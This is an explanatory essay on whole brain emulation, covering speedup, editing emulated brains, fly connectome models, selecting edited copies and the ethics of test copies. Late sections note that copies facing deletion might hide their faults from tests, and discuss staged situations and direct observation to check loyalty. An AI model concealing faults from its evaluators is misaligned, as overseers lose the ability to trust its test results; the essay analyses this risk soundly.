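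If the loop worked for a human emulation, its interface could reach far more of the brain than any implant. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts through a hole in the skull. In the first patient, in 2024, most of the threads slipped out of place. Precision Neuroscience lays a film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and in April 2025 US regulators cleared it to stay there for up to 30 days. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its device through a vein in the neck, but the device has only 16 electrodes. A program running an emulation could read or change any of 86 billion neurons, about 84 million times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant, with no surgery and no risk of infection.

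Engineers could link an emulation directly to software. To add a calculator, they could choose one group of neurons to carry the question and another to carry the answer. When the first group produced the pattern for "37 times 48", the program would compute the result and activate the pattern for 1,776 in the second. But nobody knows what those patterns look like, and they probably differ from person to person. The program would have to learn them from the emulation's activity while the emulation learned to use the program.

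A calculator on a virtual screen would need no such training, and it's not obvious how much better the direct link would be. Bostrom makes this argument about brain implants in *Superintelligence*. Human eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain has the visual machinery to make sense of them, so the slow part is understanding the information. A direct link seems more promising for output. Linguists estimate that speech carries only about 39 bits a second, so a mind that could send a diagram or a half-formed design directly might save a lot of time. It would still need a program that could recognise the design in its neural activity.

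New senses raise the same problem. Engineers could give an emulation a sense of magnetic north or of the traffic on a computer network, but its brain would still have to learn what the signals mean. Nagel and colleagues tried this with living people in 2005, using a belt that vibrated on whichever side faced north. Four people wore it for six weeks, and two reported a marked change in how they perceived space. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, have been more useful. But people who lost their hearing as adults usually need months of practice with them, and adults who were born deaf generally end up understanding less speech.

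An emulation running at 1,000 times real time would finish six months of practice in less than four and a half hours. But it would need working plasticity, which fast brain models have mostly left out so far. Speed also wouldn't help if an adult brain couldn't learn the new sense well.

The most radical proposal is to link brains to each other. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and the neuroscientist Harri Valpola start from the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, the halves can act partly independently. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse, joining two people's brains with artificial connections. A few connections might only improve communication, but enough of them might merge the two minds into one. They suggest linking the brains through an "exocortex", an artificial extension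 of the brain that would gradually learn to work with the rest of it.

The halves of one brain develop together, however, while two adults have spent their lives learning different patterns for the same things, so the link would have to translate between them. Copies of the same emulation might be much easier to join, since their neurons would match one for one when copied, but they would become harder to match as their experiences diverged. Linked minds would also have to run at the same speed and fairly close together. A signal between the halves of a living brain takes around ten milliseconds. At 1,000 times real time, it would have to arrive in ten microseconds, in which light travels three kilometres.

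### How slow the world would seem

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his point that the outside world would seem very slow to a very fast mind. To a mind running at 1,000 times real time, a ball dropped from one metre would seem to take seven and a half minutes to land, and a one-day experiment would seem to last 2.7 years. The pause between turns in a conversation, about a fifth of a second, would seem to last more than three minutes, and a five-second sentence well over an hour.

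Bostrom suggests that a fast mind could cope partly by living in a virtual world or having a tiny body. If a hand moves at the same speed but is a thousandth of the size, it finishes a gesture in a thousandth of the time. At that scale, a person 1.7 metres tall would be 1.7 millimetres tall, smaller than a fruit fly. The brain's computer wouldn't fit inside, so it would have to control the body remotely. Such a body could assemble very small parts quickly, but it wouldn't make concrete set or bacteria grow any faster.

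An emulation could slow down to human speed for a conversation, but each hour it would lose almost 42 days of thinking at its usual speed. It could also pause between sentences, or have a slower copy do the talking and then read the copy's notes. Either would make the conversation less tedious for the emulation, but the human would take just as long to answer.

Computers would seem slow too. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. That is roughly right if reading takes up most of the search. To someone running at 1,000 times real time, a web page that loads in half a second would seem to take more than eight minutes. Even through a straight glass fibre, a message from London to New York and its reply would seem to take almost a minute.

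### Which kinds of work would speed up

Amdahl's law applies here too, because running an emulation faster doesn't shorten the time it spends waiting for the outside world. The waiting shares below are only illustrative and assume an emulation running at 1,000 times real time.

| Work | What it waits for | Share of time spent waiting | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem by hand | Almost nothing | 0% | 1,000 times |
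| Programming | Compiling and testing | 1% | 91 times |
| Designing a machine | Building and testing prototypes | 10% | 10 times |
| Laboratory biology | Cells growing, chemicals reacting | 50% | 2 times |
| Breeding a new crop | Growing seasons | 90% | 1.1 times |

Programming depends partly on the speed of the computer. To a programmer running a thousand times faster than a human, a ten-minute compile would feel like a week. Writing short programs with quick tests would speed up almost as much as thinking does, but writing software to control a real factory would speed up much less. Mathematicians who relied on long computer searches would face similar delays.

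Fast minds could reduce some of the waiting by spending months of subjective time choosing the most informative experiment, running many experiments at once, or replacing some of them with simulations. But experiments can't run at the same time when each one depends on the result of the last, and a simulation is only useful where people already know enough about the subject to trust it. Most human cells in a laboratory dish take about a day to divide, however fast the scientists studying them think. A project that needed ten rounds of one-day experiments would still take at least ten days, during which its emulated scientists could live through 27 years.

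### Long years with little company

At 1,000 times real time, a weekend lasts about five and a half years. An emulation left running while its human colleagues were away for the weekend would spend those years without hearing from them. The nearest human comparisons are much shorter. In the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft near Moscow, a period the emulation would live through in twelve and a half hours of real time. The men finished the mission, but some slept badly and one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks.

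Companions running at the same speed would make a fast emulation's isolation from the human world much easier to bear. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, partly so that they can talk to each other. But every companion needs its own memory and computing power, so an owner who wanted a single very fast mind would have to pay for a small community or pause the mind whenever it had nothing to do. A paused emulation experiences no delay, so it needn't be lonely while waiting for an experiment.

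Pausing doesn't help with work that requires decades of uninterrupted thought. At this speed, a thirty-year career takes eleven days, and two centuries take less than two and a half months. No human mind has been active for two hundred years, so nobody knows whether one could keep learning or stay sane for that long.

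## Why would an emulated brain be easier to change than a living one?

Bostrom argues that a mind would be easier to alter if it were software, an advantage he calls editability. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, he gives the examples of adding neurons to one area of the cortex and making the neurons there more or less excitable (quicker or slower to fire). He writes that anyone with a whole brain emulation could easily try either change, and that the same experiments would be far more difficult in a living brain.

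The claim that an emulated brain would be easier to change than a living one depends on five properties of software. A program can read and write every variable in a brain model. Researchers can undo any change by restoring a saved snapshot of the mind. They can also repeat a run exactly and compare an edited mind with an unchanged copy.

### What software allows

Living brains are hard to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues note that single-neuron recordings from people come only from clinical settings and cover extremely small regions. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that adjust how circuits behave. Mapping the synapses requires a dead brain, so nobody can map a person's connections, change a few and observe the effect on that person. A program running an emulation could list the strength of every synapse at every time step. But it could list only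 what the modellers had included, so if they left out a neuron's dopamine receptors, nobody could inspect or change them.

Doctors and neuroscientists already have several ways to change a living brain, and all of them are blunter than an edit to a file.

| Method | What it changes | How precisely | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Receptors and chemical signals | Every cell the drug reaches that has its target | Wait for it to wear off |
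| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity | Tissue within a few millimetres of each contact | Switch off the current |
| Optogenetics | Activity of cells with an added light-sensitive protein | Chosen cell types, sometimes single cells | Switch off the light (the gene stays) |
| Gene therapy | Which proteins cells make | Cells that take up the new gene | Usually impossible |
| Surgery | The tissue itself | Millimetres | Impossible |
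| Editing an emulation | Any stored number | A single synapse | Restore a snapshot |

Drugs that imitate dopamine ease the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. They also reach the brain's reward circuits, and some patients start to gamble compulsively. In an emulation, an engineer could make the same change in the movement circuits alone.

Snapshots would matter most when an edit went badly wrong. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. The seizures eased, but for the rest of his life Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. Had he been an emulation, the surgeon could have restored the version from before the operation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggests a more everyday use, which is to save a copy of yourself at a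 moment of peak productivity and "reboot from disk" when you start to feel different. However, restoring a snapshot erases everything the mind has learned since, and it doesn't undo what the edited mind has already done in the world, such as sending an email.

Exact repetition already works for small models. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two flies and then ran the final simulations again. The second set matched all 4,692 records for each fly to within rounding error, even though most of the runs included random noise. (Computers generate such noise from a starting number, and reusing that number reproduces the noise.) Very large machines may add up numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the results, so engineers would have to fix the order. Conversations are harder to repeat,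 because a recording of the human's half would stop making sense as soon as the edited copy gave a different answer.

A person can't both take a drug and not take it, so clinical trials compare groups of different people, and the groups have to be large because people differ in so many other ways. An edited emulation could instead be compared with an unchanged copy that started out identical except for the edit. But if brain activity is chaotic, even a trivial edit would soon make the two copies diverge, and experimenters would need many runs to tell a lasting effect from chance.

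### Editing a fly's brain in software

The best-tested edits so far are to the brain model that Eon Systems later connected to a virtual fly's body. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from the wiring of 127,400 neurons in an adult female's brain. Every neuron has the same settings, and its voltage v follows the equation

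dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

Here V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. When the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to rest and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike raises g in each neuron it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. By these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

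The 0.275 is the only number Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that the motor neuron MN9 reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so its activity indicates whether the fly would try to eat.

They then edited the model in two ways, activating neurons by making them fire at a chosen rate and silencing them by deleting all their outputs. They activated each of the 200 neurons that responded most strongly to sugar alone, then silenced each one in turn while the sugar neurons fired. In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9 by themselves, and for 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth.

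For a larger test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, in software and in living flies. The tests in living flies took far more work. For each type, they bred flies that carried a light-sensitive protein in those cells, fed them a chemical that the protein needs, stuck them to a glass slide and shone a red laser at them. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four also made the fly lift it.

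Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. But activating these neurons in the model reduced MN9's firing, and activating them in living flies suppressed feeding, as the model predicted. The model was also right about the strength of the effect. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from responding to very sweet water, while activating the Ir94e neurons did not.

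Overall, 91% of 164 predictions held. This figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because most of the 106 types do nothing to the proboscis, and someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right about 87% of them. Without the test of those types, the accuracy is 84%. That accuracy does come from the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations.

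The model's failures are just as informative for anyone who hopes to edit a brain. No neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies but not in the model, perhaps because it quiets another inhibitory neuron that is normally active. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies, but silencing it in the model makes little difference. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases peptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene that cells need to make peptides, the flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silent. The review *Connectomes* points out that such a simulation copies only the wiring and its builders have to assume how the neurons behave, whereas learning and chemical signals keep changing a living brain.

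Other groups have since tested similar predictions. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* reports an experiment on neurons that connect directly to the output fibres of the fly's escape neurons. Weak electric pulses to the escape neurons triggered the jump and flight muscles about 20% of the time. When the researchers also activated the connecting neurons with light, the same pulses worked almost every time.

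### From simple edits to difficult ones

The simplest edit is to multiply one set of numbers. To make a region more excitable, an engineer could lower the firing threshold of its neurons, without knowing what the region does. In the fly model, lowering the threshold by one millivolt would cut the number of simultaneous inputs a resting neuron needs to fire from about 160 to about 140. In some cases the effect of an edit is mild. When Shiu and colleagues weakened every synapse by 30% and raised the sensory input to compensate, about 90% of the model's predictions stayed the same, though water-sensing neurons became much worse at triggering feeding.

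The main danger is that neurons which excite each other may never stop firing. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found this problem in a model of 172,433 neurons that uses the same settings. Any odour activated about 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, which help to store memories of smells, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% of these cells respond to an odour. Cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength brought the typical figure in the model down to about 7%. Strengthening that output in a healthy emulation could create a fault.

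Several small edits can also have a much larger effect together than apart. Minnick and colleagues silenced eleven types of neuron in the smell pathway, first one type at a time and then all at once. Adding up the separate effects would have left 40% of the Kenyon cells active, but only 3% were active when all eleven types were silenced. So an engineer who had tested each edit alone couldn't assume the combination was safe.

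An engineer would imitate a lesion by setting the outputs of the chosen neurons to zero. Minnick and colleagues did this in a simulated fly to the 4,608 neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. The fly still walked and avoided walls, but it reached none of three odour sources, while the intact fly always reached all three. (The researchers wrote the rule that steers the body, and the network only controls how strongly the fly turns towards or away from an odour.) When the same number of neurons were removed at random, the fly reached an average of 2.55 sources. Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses ended navigation and almost stopped the legs.

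Sotala, following Shulman, expects emulations to reproduce the effects of drugs and genetic engineering as well as surgery. To simulate a drug, an emulation would need to include which neurons carry the receptor the drug acts on and what that receptor does to the cell. Wiring maps mostly lack this information, and a wrong guess can change behaviour. For example, glutamate, a common signalling chemical, can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons. When Shiu and colleagues changed it from inhibitory to excitatory throughout their model of the fly brain, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. Some drugs, including antidepressants, usually take weeks to work, so an emulation would also need to reproduce the slow changes they set off.

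An engineer who added neurons to an emulated cortex would have to add each one to the file and give it connections. The obvious method is to duplicate existing neurons, but every neuron they connect to would then receive twice the input, which could cause a seizure. Halving the strength of each connection solves that problem, but leaves the brain working much as it did before. Any benefit would have to come later, as the duplicates learned different things.

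An emulation is easier to fix when researchers know exactly what is missing. In living flies, the neuron that triggers an escape jump connects to the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical synapse, which the wiring map doesn't show. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the signal didn't get through until they added a connection by hand on each side. When they set its strength equal to 208 ordinary synapses, the motor neuron fired once for every spike it received. They knew where to put the connection because other researchers had already found it in real flies.

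Guan and colleagues show that misplaced connections can do damage that is easy to miss. In a walking leg, the muscles that bend a joint alternate with those that straighten it. The researchers swapped about a quarter of the input between the motor neurons for these two muscle groups, while keeping the total excitation and inhibition each neuron received almost unchanged. In one fly's circuits, the rhythm survived but the opposing groups fired together. The second fly's circuits also lost coordination, though they did not meet some of the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Checking only whether the leg neurons were still rhythmically active would not have revealed the problem in either fly.

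An engineer could also change the brain's learning rules, which set how fast activity strengthens or weakens synapses and what triggers the change. A faster rule might help someone learn the piano in fewer lessons. It might also overwrite older memories or lead the person to learn the wrong thing.

Minnick and colleagues saw the second problem. They added a rule that weakened certain synapses of the Kenyon cells whenever a punishment signal arrived. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to an odour, and afterwards none did. But the flies avoided the odour even if it had been absent during the punishment, because their Kenyon cells fired all the time. After the researchers repaired the smell pathway, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had been present during the punishment. The speed of learning also mattered. At one setting all 20 flies still went to the odour after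 training, and at three times that setting none did.

**Motives.** Bostrom expects it to be easy to change how pleasant or unpleasant an emulation's life feels. In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he suggests doing this with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. An engineer might strengthen the circuits that signal reward, or change what activates them. Sotala describes removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Nobody knows of a single number that controls human motives, but in the simulated fly, one number determines whether it seeks out odours. This number is calculated from neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. When Minnick and colleagues held it at zero in an intact fly, the fly walked normally but reached nothing.

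Boredom and fatigue are also useful, since they stop people from working on hopeless projects forever. Sotala worries more about wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that its goals seem to have been met. He imagines an emulation that can't bear the deaths of its friends and gives itself the delusion that they are alive. The emulation may not want to be cured afterwards, so a snapshot would help only if someone else had the authority to restore it.

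Adding a memory would mean changing many synapses in a way that fits the connections the brain already has. Bostrom thinks that swapping memories needs a common format, which the first emulations would lack, since two people who both speak Spanish have learned it with different synapses. The synapses that store one memory may also store others. When Minnick and colleagues trained the simulated fly to avoid one odour, 70 to 96% of the change carried over to a second odour that activated three of the same five groups of smell receptors.

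Researchers can create a simple memory without decoding anything. In 2013, a team at MIT marked the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a box. They later reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. Back in the first box, the mouse froze, although nothing bad had happened to it there. The experiment linked two things the mouse's brain could already represent. An engineer could do the same to an emulation more precisely, but couldn't use this method to teach it Spanish.

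Copies of the same emulation are a partial exception. If one copy learns Spanish while the other is paused, an engineer could transfer the changed synapses to the paused copy, but that would only make it identical to the first. If both copies have been learning, the two sets of changes may interfere with each other.

### Access without understanding

An engineer who can change any number in a file still has to work out which one to change. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for software so tangled that a change to one part breaks another. Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives some reasons for the tangle: brains have dense connections everywhere, seem less modular than ordinary programs, and don't separate memory from processing. A programmer can often replace a database without changing the code that uses it, but the synapses that store a person's memories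 also carry out the person's thinking. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson tells Horgan that emulations would inherit their desires from the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans.

Full access hasn't made large models easy to understand so far. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that large spiking models have so many variables, and take so much computing power to run, that they are substantially harder to explore and interpret than simplified ones.

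Still, access can also help researchers understand a brain. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) modelled 4,604 neurons involved in controlling a fly's front legs. In the model, they activated 933 of the neurons that carry commands from the brain, one at a time, and only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg neurons. One of the best was a type already known to start walking. Another, DNb08, was a new prediction, and activating it in living flies made their legs move rhythmically.

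Pugliese and colleagues looked for the source of the rhythm by silencing neurons one by one and restoring any whose loss stopped the rhythm. In 636 of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained. Nobody could carry out this search in a living animal, because the animal would have to survive thousands of deletions and have some of the deleted neurons restored.

The three neurons may not be the whole answer. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that a team that traced connections and tested living flies found a circuit of five neurons, only one of which was among the three. Guan and colleagues also found that rewired networks often produced a stronger rhythm than the real wiring, so a rhythm in a model is weak evidence that the fly produces its own rhythm the same way. Rhythm is also easy to measure, whereas a similar search for the neurons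 behind someone's sense of humour would need a test for humour that worked thousands of times.

The objection therefore applies to some edits much more than others. Changing a region's excitability, copying a lesion and restoring a snapshot require little more than knowing where the relevant neurons are. The main obstacle to simulating drugs is missing data about receptors, which better maps could supply. Engineers could add neurons or change learning rules without a full theory of the brain, but they would have to try many versions. Salamon suggests this when she points out that evolution also works by trying variations. Trial and error may also allow crude changes to motives, such as reducing fatigue, but making someone care about a particular cause would require knowledge that nobody has.

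Transferring skills between different people is the furthest off. An emulation that wanted to speak Spanish would probably have to take lessons like anyone else.

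## How quickly could changes to an emulated brain be tested?

Trial and error suits software better than living brains because every trial can start from the same mind. Shulman proposed improving emulations with an evolutionary algorithm, an idea Sotala later took up. A team alters thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, gives them all the same tests, keeps the best one as the template for the next round, and deletes the rest to free up the computers.

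Changes to an emulation could come from education as well as from edits to its brain. Shulman suggests that a team could teach each copy the same subject by a different method and build the next generation from those that learned it best. He also considers edits that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and expects most of them to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, though a few might make it more productive. Some of these improvements would work only for copies of the same person, while others would also help unrelated emulations.

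The team doesn't need a theory of the brain for any of this, because it chooses between copies by their results. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. The team could likewise keep an edit that made a copy better at chess without knowing why it worked. The drawback is that after many rounds the team might have a much better mind but understand it no more than the first one.

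### A round with a thousand copies

Suppose a team makes a thousand copies of one emulation, gives each a different random edit and tests them all at the same time for one subjective month at 100 times real time. A month has about 730 hours, so the tests would take about 7.3 hours.

To estimate how good the winner would be, suppose the true effects of the edits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one unit. This unit measures how much the edited copies differ from one another, which may be far less than people do. With a perfect test, the best of 1,000 copies would on average be 3.2 units better than the average edited copy.

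Luck affects scores on real tests. If it adds as much variance as true ability does, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √2, or about 1.41 units. The best score is then about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 units above the average. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner's true value is only about 2.3 units above that of the average edited copy.

The average edited copy is also worse than the original, since random changes to a working system mostly do damage. If the average harm is 2 units, the winner would be only 0.3 units better than the original on average, but its test score would overstate this gain about ninefold, at 2.6 units. Roughly one time in three, the winner would be worse than the original. The team would therefore have to test it again, alongside an unedited copy, before building the next generation from it.

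The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. A copy-month is one copy tested for one subjective month.

| Assumption changed | Copy-months | Winner compared with average edited copy | Winner compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| 100 copies | 100 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 copies | 10,000 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| 1 million copies | 1,000,000 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
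| No luck in the scores | 1,000 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Luck causes three quarters of the variance | 1,000 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Tests last four months | 4,000 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Average harm of 1 unit | 1,000 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Average harm of 3 units | 1,000 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Extra copies help less and less. Testing a million copies instead of a thousand would raise a team's gain from 0.3 to 1.4 units. The team could do almost as well with a thousand if it understood the brain well enough to halve the average harm. The loop can work without a theory, but even a rough one could save a lot of computing.

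Longer tests are often a better use of computing power than more copies. If luck varies independently from month to month, testing 1,000 copies for four months instead of one cuts the variance due to luck to a quarter and raises the gain to 0.9 units. Testing 4,000 copies for one month would take the same computing power, but the gain would be only about 0.6 units.

The bell curve is the shakiest assumption, because the winner comes from its far end, where nobody has data. Perhaps an adult brain is so well tuned that no random edit would improve it more than slightly, in which case testing a million copies would achieve little more than testing a thousand. Or a few rare edits might help far more than a bell curve predicts. A team could find out only by running the tests.

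Even with simple model neurons, running a thousand copies at 100 times real time would take 10^23 useful operations a second, about a thousand times the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus. A machine that delivered 10^20 would have to run the copies one after another, and the round of tests would take ten months. If the simulation used only 1% of the machine's computing power, as the largest brain model so far did, the round would take 83 years.

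### What the tests could miss

Some harms take longer than a month to appear. Antipsychotic drugs, for example, can cause involuntary movements of the face and tongue that often begin only after months or years of treatment. Sotala accepts that edits could cause unseen long-term problems and suggests intensive tests over an extended period. An emulation running at 100 times real time would go through ten subjective years in about five weeks. Testing more copies at once can't shorten that, because a copy has to run for all ten years to show the long-term effects.

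Testing all thousand copies for ten years would take 120 times as much computing as testing them for a month. A sensible team would probably test every copy for a month and only the ten best for ten years, which adds 1,200 copy-months to the first 1,000. But it would miss any edit whose benefits appeared only after the first month.

A month-long test that involved the outside world, such as negotiating with ordinary people, would still take a month.

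Testing an edit on a thousand copies of one person is also less informative than testing it on a thousand different people. The copies have the same memories, education and weaknesses, so an edit that helps all of them may harm somebody else. If the original tends to overlook some kind of mistake, the copies will probably overlook it too, including any copies the team uses to mark the tests.

Every copy would also share the brain model's faults. A thousand copies of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, for example, would all underestimate how much the Usnea neurons matter for feeding, so their agreement would not show that the estimate was right.

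The choice of test can also mislead the team. Suppose the team counts how many computer programs each copy finishes in a month. The winner may be a better programmer, or it may have stopped checking its work. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix this problem. In the worked example, imagine that half the variance came from a knack for the test itself instead of from luck. A retest would again put the winner 4.6 units ahead of the average edited copy, and the team would believe it had gained 2.6 units when the useful gain was 0.3. Over many rounds, selecting copies by their test scores could also change what the mind wants.

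Emulated people might guess what the tests were for, and a copy that expected the team to delete low scorers would have good reason to hide its faults. Shulman proposes exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software to determine a copy's loyalties. Staged situations only work if the copies believe they are real, so the team would have to deceive its subjects. Direct observation would not require deception, but nobody yet knows how to identify loyalty from the activity of 86 billion neurons.

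### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

Neuroscientists already use part of this loop. They search through huge numbers of possible experiments in software, then try the most promising ones on living animals. They run the search on a digital twin, an artificial neural network trained to predict how particular neurons in a particular animal respond.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. They trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. To model a new mouse, they left this network unchanged and fitted only the parts specific to that animal. These parts describe where its eyes point, how its running and pupil size affect its brain activity, and what each neuron responds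 to.

The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best any model could achieve given the neurons' noise. Models built on the shared network typically scored above 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, while models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The twins also predicted responses to moving patterns and flashing dots, although they were trained only on natural videos.

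Wang and colleagues then repeated a classic experiment in software. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to patterns at one particular angle. The researchers measured these preferred angles in three living mice and compared them with the twins' predictions. The typical error was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences and 7 degrees for a broader group covering 43% of neurons, compared with 45 degrees for random guesses.

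Researchers can also keep showing new videos to a twin after its mouse has died. They can do this with one of the mice that Wang and colleagues modelled, which came from the MICrONS project. The project recorded the mouse's visual cortex and then sliced a cubic millimetre of it for a wiring map. Each recording session yielded only 42 minutes of usable training data on average.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested predictions more directly in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, completing the cycle of recording, modelling and testing in two days. On the first day they showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded the neurons' responses. Overnight they trained a model on these responses and used it to design 20 images for each neuron they wanted to test. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while each producing, according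 to the model, at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. On the second day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the designed images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image.

The model was nearly right but a little too optimistic. As in the worked example, this may be because a search through many candidates tends to pick some that the model overrates, just as the best of a thousand copies owes part of its score to luck. Only the second day's recordings could show how large the error was.

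The software search tested far more images than an experiment on animals could. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of photographs through their model, and only 0.006% of them reached the 85% level. At the pace of the first day's recordings, a mouse would have needed more than a year without a break to see all 41 million.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search in macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session, and the models then predicted responses to 1.2 million. The models were accurate enough to use for 98% of the neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 52% in V4, where neurons respond to more complex features. Wang and colleagues found no such drop between V1 and the higher visual areas of the mouse. If the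 macaque result is the better guide, twins of the brain areas behind human judgement could be much less reliable.

These studies are good evidence that software can pick a few worthwhile experiments out of millions. They are much weaker evidence about testing edits. A digital twin's connections don't correspond to the mouse's own, so researchers can change the twin's visual input, but changing a number inside it isn't equivalent to changing a synapse. A twin could help with experiments like Shulman's on teaching methods, but not with his experiments on drugs and surgery. The mouse twins also cover only passive viewing, so they can't show how an animal would act on what it saw.

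To test an edit, researchers need a model that contains the part they want to change. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an Allen Institute model that reproduces a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its builders compared its firing rates and responses to moving stripes with recordings from living mice. Shiu and colleagues went further by trying edits in both software and living flies, but those edits only switched neurons on or off, and none was meant to make a fly more capable.

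### What people would owe the test copies

In the worked example, about 977 of the thousand copies would be less capable than the original. Some would barely notice the difference, while others might be psychotic or in constant pain. Together, the thousand copies would experience 83 years of life in 7.3 hours, and then the team would delete all but one.

Whether this would wrong anyone depends partly on whether emulations have experiences. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggests judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he would assume that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he proposes giving emulated animals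 virtual painkillers or building them without a pain system. Either could distort a test, since animals learn partly through pain.

He applies the same caution to humans. He told Live Science that early scans might be faulty, and that people would have a duty to look after the resulting brain-damaged emulations. If it's wrong to switch off a human patient, it would also be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge quotes his concern that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

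The loop would produce such patients quickly. The computers in the worked example could run 100,000 minds in real time, and each round would leave up to 999 rejected copies to care for. After fifty rounds, or about three weeks, these copies could take up half the computing power and need fifty times as much memory as the original thousand copies. The team could instead store each one as an 8,000-terabyte file and hope for a cure, but it's unclear whether that would be an acceptable way to treat a person.

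Deleting a copy may not be as bad as killing someone. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which one dies and returns from a backup without its latest memories. Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers thought the person would survive, or leaned that way, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. A healthy volunteer who thought the person would survive might see deletion after a month-long test as no worse than forgetting the month. But deletion wouldn't undo any suffering during that month, and the damaged copies would probably do most of the suffering.

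Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, object to nearly every step of such a programme. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years but takes just under two calendar years. If each copy of Emma ran at 100 times real time, this stage would require more than 50,000 copies running at once. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company would wrong her, including creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer and deceiving her about what is real.

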